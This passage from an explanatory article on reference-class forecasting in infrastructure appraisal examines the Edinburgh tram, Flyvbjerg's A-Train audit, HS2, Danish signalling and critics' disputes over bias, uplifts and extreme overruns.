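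Flyvbjerg and Budzier also describe how the promoter justified a lower uplift. In 2005 the promoter ignored the 2004 rail data and used the older Mott MacDonald review, classing the tram as standard civil engineering. That group contained only three projects, all roads, and choosing it lowered the starting uplift from 66% to 44%. The promoter then reduced the uplift to 24%, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks. The available funding was 54% above the base cost, and the promoter claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within that funding. Based on the rail data, the chance of exceeding it was just over 20%.

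The promoter had dropped the separate uplift by the final business case and relied on a simulation, in which experts list possible problems and guess the likelihood and cost of each, and a computer draws many random combinations. The simulation produced a contingency of 15%, supposedly a P90, when the P90 for past railways was 68%. The promoter argued that this allowed for more risk than the official requirement, which was the average simulated cost of the risks plus 6% of the total. Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculated that the official rule required £73 million for both phases of the scheme, while the promoter's P90 was only £52 million.

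The promoter also expected its contracts to pass so much risk to the builders that hardly any optimism bias would remain. Flyvbjerg told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry that a new procurement approach justifies a smaller uplift only if it has a record of better results. He was judging, in hindsight, a project that had set aside his own method, but the promoter's arithmetic was wrong by the rules of the time. Those rules were also weak, since following them exactly would have added only about 14% to the base cost, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier criticise the official 6% as too low.

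### Auditing someone else's forecast

Investors can use a reference class to check someone else's forecast. In his paper on due diligence, Flyvbjerg sets out an eight-step audit and applies it to a planned multibillion-dollar railway, which he calls the "A-Train" to hide its identity. An investor commissioned the audit after the promoters asked it to bear a substantial part of the risk of low passenger numbers.

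1. Describe the forecast. The promoters expected 14.1 million passengers in the first year and 17.7 million ten years later. They put the chance of a shortfall of 15% or more at 5%.
2. Establish a benchmark. Flyvbjerg used 61 comparable rail forecasts, having dropped one outlier. Actual first-year traffic averaged 59% of the forecast, and the median was 51%.
3. Compare the forecast with the benchmark. In the past projects, 80% had shortfalls of 15% or more. The promoters also expected traffic to climb from 60% to 100% of its full level within five years, but in 11 past projects it had climbed only from 41% to 55% of the forecast.
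4. Check the forecaster's record. The forecaster, a large consultancy, listed more than 20 similar forecasts but would not or could not document how accurate they had been. Flyvbjerg had data on two of them, which had overestimated first-year demand by 175% and 500%.
5. Look for further risks. The promoters expected the airport branch to carry at most 14% of passengers but earn at least 35% of revenue. Forecasts for four earlier airport lines had been too high by 147% on average.
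6. Work out the expected outcome. At 59% of the forecast, the A-Train would carry 8.3 million passengers in its first year. Flyvbjerg gave a 50% chance of between 4.9 and 11.0 million, and a 90% chance of between 2.1 and 15.5 million.
7. Ask the forecaster to comment. The consultancy replied that private funding makes forecasts more accurate and that the A-Train was unique.
8. Decide whether the forecast is too high or too low, and by how much. Flyvbjerg concluded that it was probably at least 69% too high, and the investor decided not to invest.

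Flyvbjerg responded to the point about private funding by citing five privately funded railways that had attracted an average of 30% of their forecast traffic, while 56 public railways averaged 62%. The A-Train's forecaster had worked on two of the five. The other three still averaged about 32%, but three railways are too few to settle the question.

The fourth and fifth steps suggested that the A-Train forecast was worse than most, but Flyvbjerg gave it the benefit of the doubt and treated it as typical when he calculated the expected outcome. He also used the average result, although the median implies that the A-Train had an even chance of carrying fewer than 7.2 million passengers.

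Flyvbjerg describes this as a test of the procedure, but it tested only whether an auditor could carry out the steps. He does not report whether anyone built the A-Train or how many people used it. The promoters might have been right, since nine of the 62 past forecasts had not been too high. He calls for statistical studies of whether such audits improve forecasts.

### Firing the forecaster

Flyvbjerg takes the idea of "firing the forecaster" from the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who were writing about finance. He thinks dismissal may be too lenient. In his view, forecasters who make honest mistakes should retrain, but those who mislead on purpose should lose their jobs and, if they cause serious damage, face lawsuits or prosecution. He also wants professional bodies to discipline members for unethical forecasts, and clients to reward accurate ones. In 2012, 700 investors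 in a bankrupt Brisbane toll road were backing a A$150 million claim against its traffic forecaster, the first such case he knew of.

Forecasters who lose nothing by being wrong have little reason to be careful, so there is a good case for some liability, but it is hard to prove who deserves it. Flyvbjerg calls the A-Train forecast "garbage", but also a normal, state-of-the-art forecast like thousands made every year. If most of the profession works this way, a large error is weak evidence about one forecaster's honesty, and the forecaster can cite standard practice as a defence. Even an honest forecast of 8.3 million passengers could have missed badly, given Flyvbjerg's own range of 2.1 to 15.5 million.

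A record of many forecasts would be better evidence, because random errors tend to cancel out while a consistent bias does not. It would not show whether a forecaster was lying or overly optimistic, but a client has reason to avoid both.

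## How well the forecasts have done and what critics dispute

The best test of reference-class forecasting would compare many forecasts with final costs. It could measure how close the forecasts came or how often projects stayed within budget. More projects stay within budget whenever budgets grow, even if the forecasts are no more accurate. For example, tripling every estimate would prevent almost all overruns. P80 estimates are accurate if about 80% of projects stay within them, so rates of 60% and 99% would both indicate inaccurate forecasts.

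### British projects before and after 2003

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 British transport projects that each cost more than $100 million, won approval after 2003 and finished before 2019. Their costs overran by 5% on average. Britain had not kept the records of older projects, so for comparison Park used the 2002 Mott MacDonald review, in which 50 large public projects had overrun by 38%.

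Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had set budgets by simulating a list of risks, much as the promoter of the Edinburgh tram did. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did. American planners aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of their projects stayed within budget.

| Overrun against budget | Projects | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Worst |
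|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, P50 budgets | 39 | 5.3% | −4.8% | 39.7 | 176% |
| Britain, budgets raised to P70 | 39 | −4.7% | −13.8% | 35.8 | 150% |
| United States, P70 budgets | 68 | 7.7% | 0% | 27.2 | 127% |

Park counts contingency as part of the budget, so larger budgets could account for the whole fall in the average overrun from 38% to 5%. Adding 31% to every budget would have the same effect. The fall still matters, because the method is meant to bring the average error close to zero. But individual British projects finished anywhere from 58% under budget to 176% over, and their results varied more than those of the American projects.

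The British result, with 24 of 39 projects (62%) staying within budget, is compatible with an accurate P50. If the true chance for each project were 50%, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of at least 24 staying within budget.

Whether the method caused the improvement is less clear. Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, while the 2002 review covered public projects of many kinds. Roads had overrun by only about 20% in Flyvbjerg's original data, so 38% is probably too high a baseline. The uplifts may also have been small. If most of Park's roads had only the 3% that the Department for Transport asked for before the 2020 revision, something else must have caused most of the improvement.

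The American comparison has a similar weakness. Park raised the British budgets by about 10% to turn them into P70s, and the difference between the two countries' average overruns is statistically significant only after that adjustment (p = 0.03). For roads alone, it is not significant even then (p = 0.09). The American planners clearly missed their own target, but we can't infer from this how reference-class forecasts would have done on the same projects. Park also left out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete, when much of the increase happens.

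Flyvbjerg had expected the method to help little where political pressure is the main cause of bad forecasts. But Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should also correct deliberate understatement, as long as independent agencies do the checking. Park reads the results as support for Kahneman, but did not measure how much political pressure each project was under, so the data cannot show which of them is right.

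### Comparisons with other methods

In *Synergies Strategies for Cost Contingency*, Sing, Kazeem and colleagues (2026) compared reference-class forecasting with a probabilistic risk analysis on 33 finished Hong Kong projects worth over HK$36 billion. The reference-class forecasts had an average error of −1.25% at P70 and −7.53% at P80, against −17.16% for the risk analysis. P80 budgets are larger than P70 budgets, so a more negative error must mean that projects finished further below budget. The risk analysis therefore set aside too much money, while the reference-class forecasts were smaller and more accurate on average. This is good evidence that the method does more than inflate budgets.

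However, reference-class forecasting was the more accurate method in only 18 of the 33 projects, and the risk analysis did better on drainage works. If a coin toss decided which method won each project, reference-class forecasting would still win 18 or more over a third of the time. Large errors can also cancel out in an average. The difference between the methods is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that could simply mean that one method consistently produced smaller budgets.

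In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare a reference class to the odds in a casino, and argue that on average nobody will do better than by sticking to those odds. They count a dozen independent evaluations in support and cite eight. The studies that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed are more mixed:

- Bayram and Al-Jibouri used 420 Turkish public buildings. Reference-class forecasting was generally the most accurate method before the design stage, but two other statistical methods did better once there was a design.
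- Batselier and Vanhoucke found that it beat two standard methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.
- Fridgeirsson looked at 110 Icelandic transport projects and saw no urgent need for it, because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.
- Lordan-Perret and colleagues applied it to the dismantling of nine American nuclear plants. Traditional methods could do better at moderate levels of certainty, and reference-class forecasting tended to do better at higher levels of risk.

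Two of the eight evaluations that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite also give only partial support. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic tested a hybrid of reference-class forecasting and ordinary contingency on Australian roads. The hybrid performed better than ordinary contingency but worse than a risk-based method, though the sample for that method was small. Bordley found that combining a reference class with a model of the project gave smaller errors than using either alone, but the decisions in the study were simulated.

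Many of these tests apply the method to projects that had already finished. Park objects that such tests provide little evidence about real use, since nobody was trying to get those forecasts approved. They can show that the arithmetic works on honest inputs, but not what promoters do once they know that an uplift will be added to their estimates.

When De Reyck and colleagues reviewed the 2020 British uplifts, they wanted the consultants to test the uplifts on projects left out of the reference classes, and to compare forecasts made since 2004 with what the projects actually cost. The second check would be more informative, because the planners who made those forecasts knew about uplifts. The reviewers still considered an outside view best for early forecasts, but they thought machine learning applied to individual activities could do better once detailed plans exist.

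### The Danish signalling programme

In January 2009 the Danish parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace all the country's railway signalling. Rail Net Denmark, which manages the tracks, had set the budget with reference-class forecasting. Themsen (2019) followed the programme in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*. In November 2015 Rail Net Denmark announced that the work was harder than expected, and its chief executive, its finance chief and the programme's director soon resigned. Over the next two years the new managers said they would spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and scale back the programme's ambitions.

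Themsen concludes that reference-class forecasting does not make estimates more accurate. Themsen argues that an estimate always results from the tools and efforts of many people with a stake in it, so nobody can remove its bias by bypassing human judgement, as the method's advocates hope to do.

One programme cannot show that forecasts are inaccurate in general, and a programme can use up its reserve without exceeding its budget. The delay and the reduced ambitions are clearer failures. A study that compared only cost with budget might even count this programme as a success, and every cost comparison above has the same weakness.

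### High Speed 2

High Speed 2 (HS2) is a railway under construction between London and Birmingham. When the government approved construction in 2020, the Department for Transport relied mainly on reference-class forecasting to set the contingency. According to Stewart's *Major Transport Governance and Assurance Review* (2025), the estimate at 2019 prices was £35 billion, the target for the state company building the line was £40 billion (P50), and the total budget was £45 billion (P75).

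The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) gives a current cost estimate of £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion, in a mix of past and current prices. Excluding inflation, the increase since 2020 is about £36 billion to £37 billion, or more than 100% at the low end of the range. The auditors attribute the increase mainly to underestimation, inefficient delivery and changes of scope. They expect a firmer estimate in spring 2027.

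Flyvbjerg and colleagues defend the Edinburgh forecast by pointing out that one project in five should exceed its P80 estimate. By the same reasoning, one in four should exceed its P75, but a doubling of the cost is much harder to attribute to chance.

Stewart considers the percentiles too optimistic and suggests P70 for the target and P95 for the total. These higher percentiles would have helped, but probably not enough. The 2004 rail uplift for 95% certainty was 80%, which raises the £35 billion estimate to £63 billion, while doubling it gives £70 billion. The 2013 budget for this part of the line, £21.4 billion at 2011 prices, had already proved too low, even though *The Economic Case for HS2 Cost and risk status report* described it as a P95.

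The uplifts were also low. The increase from £35 billion to £45 billion is 29%, and at most 40% of the railways in the 2004 class had kept their cost overruns within that. Either the forecasters used a more favourable class, or the £35 billion already included some allowance for risk.

Budzier (2026), who runs Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that made the forecast, blames the estimate it was based on. If planners have made the starting figure too low through immature designs, long lists of exclusions and hopeful assumptions, no percentage added to it will fix it. There is evidence that this happened. *Full Business Case HS2 Phase One*, which supported the 2020 approval, records that in October 2018 the main contractors had called their target prices unachievable. Stewart found that the costs in those contracts had been pushed down to what seemed affordable.

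This defence implicitly concedes that the outside view depends on someone having checked the inside view. Past planners also pushed their estimates down, and the uplift is supposed to correct for that. It falls short only if HS2's estimate was pushed down much further than those in the reference class, and the only way to find that out in advance is to examine the project itself.

### Bias or error

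Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and others reject the idea that bias causes most overruns. They put more weight on complexity, uncertainty, scope changes and the limits of what forecasters can know. They add that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that team members on large projects may correct each other's optimism. In a 2018 article, Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called a single uplift for all uncertainties "a gross oversimplification of reality".

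Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that changes of scope, bad ground and bad weather cause overruns but are not root causes, because planners know such things happen yet underestimate them on project after project. They also repeat Flyvbjerg's argument that the errors are too one-sided to be honest mistakes (p < 0.001). Love's own sample of 58 Australian projects is similarly one-sided, since 95% of them overran. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also cite interviews in which planners admitted to changing figures. One had repeatedly raised passenger forecasts and lowered cost estimates for a local politician who wanted a federal grant.

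The interviews show that deception happens, but not how common it is. The statistical argument rules out only errors that are equally likely in either direction. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of costing £100 million, a 30% chance of costing £130 million and a 10% chance of costing £250 million. A planner who honestly reports the most likely cost will say £100 million. Such projects would never finish under budget and would overrun by 24% on average. So one-sided errors don't prove that planners are deluded or lying, although planners who saw this happen for decades ought to start reporting the average instead.

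The uplift corrects a persistent gap whatever its cause, so a forecaster can use the method without settling the dispute. The cause matters more for deciding what else a government should do. It needs penalties and independent checks if promoters lie, but needs to finish the design before committing if scope keeps growing because designs are immature. Ika, Love and Jeffrey Pinto have since argued that bias and error together cause the gap, which seems more plausible than either alone. De Reyck and colleagues add that budgets should allow for changes of scope unless the project goes back for fresh approval when its scope changes.

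### Lowered estimates and spent reserves

A promoter who expects an uplift can lower the estimate to cancel it out. Suppose an honest estimate for a railway is £100 million, and the promoter thinks the funder will not pay more than that. With a P80 uplift of 57%, the promoter submits £64 million, and the uplift brings the budget back to about £100 million. Such projects would enter the reference class and raise the uplifts only after they had finished, perhaps ten years later.

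Flyvbjerg's safeguards against this are independent review, penalties, and checks of unit costs against similar projects, all of which he proposed for misleading forecasts in general. Budzier likewise wants an honest base estimate before anyone applies an uplift. These measures take more work than reading a percentage off a curve, and they need reviewers who do not depend on the promoter.

Graham Winch and others worry that managers will spend a reserve because it is there. To prevent this, Flyvbjerg proposes holding the reserve in layers above the managers' own budgets and releasing it only when a real risk occurs. He and his colleagues also recommend giving everyone involved incentives to stay within budget and choosing a delivery team with a good record on similar work.

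Half of the British projects in Park's figures finished at least 4.8% under budget, which suggests that managers do not always spend what they are given. On HS2, the government layered the budget by holding back the last £5 billion under the joint control of two departments, but costs still exceeded the total. Stewart thinks a budget that is too small can also weaken control, because managers stop taking a target seriously once they can no longer meet it.

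### Extreme overruns

A P80 does not measure how bad the worst fifth of outcomes can be. For many types of project the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme overruns are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. A small reference class can easily include none of them. If one railway in a hundred ends in disaster, a class of 46 has a 63% chance of containing no such case.

Past overruns include the cost of whatever surprised earlier planners, so a reference-class forecast allows for surprises of the usual size. Some critics say that past data can measure known risks but not true surprises. They are right only about kinds of problems that no project in the class has had.

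In a 2023 book with Dan Gardner, Flyvbjerg accepts that budgeting for the extremes is impractical, because few funders could afford to add 200% or 300% to every estimate. He advises managers instead to "cut off the fat tail" by identifying the causes of the worst overruns and dealing with them in advance. On HS2, an obvious candidate was the decision to design the railway for very high speeds. Stewart heard that reusing the design of Britain's existing high-speed line, with slower trains, would have reduced both cost and risk. In 2026 the government lowered the planned top speed from 360 to 320 km/h, partly to avoid testing that might have shown the higher speed to be unfeasible. The builders expect this to save £1 billion to £2.5 billion, but the government had already spent more than £40 billion by then.

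Cantarelli and colleagues find the advice reasonable but incomplete. Nobody has shown how much mitigation is enough, or how far it should reduce the uplift. Flyvbjerg's 2004 rule suggests keeping the full uplift until there is evidence of better results. That protects the budget, but the project must then pay for both the mitigation and the contingency.

### Good projects turned down

Higher cost estimates also change which projects go ahead. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan studied how using reference-class forecasting at the outset would have affected 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank and built between 1975 and 2015. Cantarelli and colleagues report that the method would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs. Overall, it would not have improved the economic performance of the World Bank's hydropower projects.

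An uplift treats every project in a class alike. With an uplift *u*, a project passes only if its estimated benefits are more than 1 + *u* times its estimated costs. Dams have overrun by 96% on average, so a new dam would need estimated benefits nearly twice its estimated costs. A carefully estimated dam with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 would fail, even if it would have come in on budget.

Appraisals that use the P80 are deliberately pessimistic and will usually reject more good projects than those that use average overruns. A partial remedy is to use the average when deciding whether a project is worthwhile, as the Department for Transport now does, and to keep the P80 for setting budgets. Several researchers also combine the outside view with evidence about the particular project, which could prevent some of these rejections.

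Approving a bad project can be just as costly. The Department for Transport calculates that if it had known HS2's current costs in 2020, it would have expected only 30p to 40p of benefits for each pound spent. Finishing the line now looks worthwhile, with an estimated £1.50 to £6.40 of benefits per pound, because this estimate leaves out the money already spent and counts the cost of cancelling.
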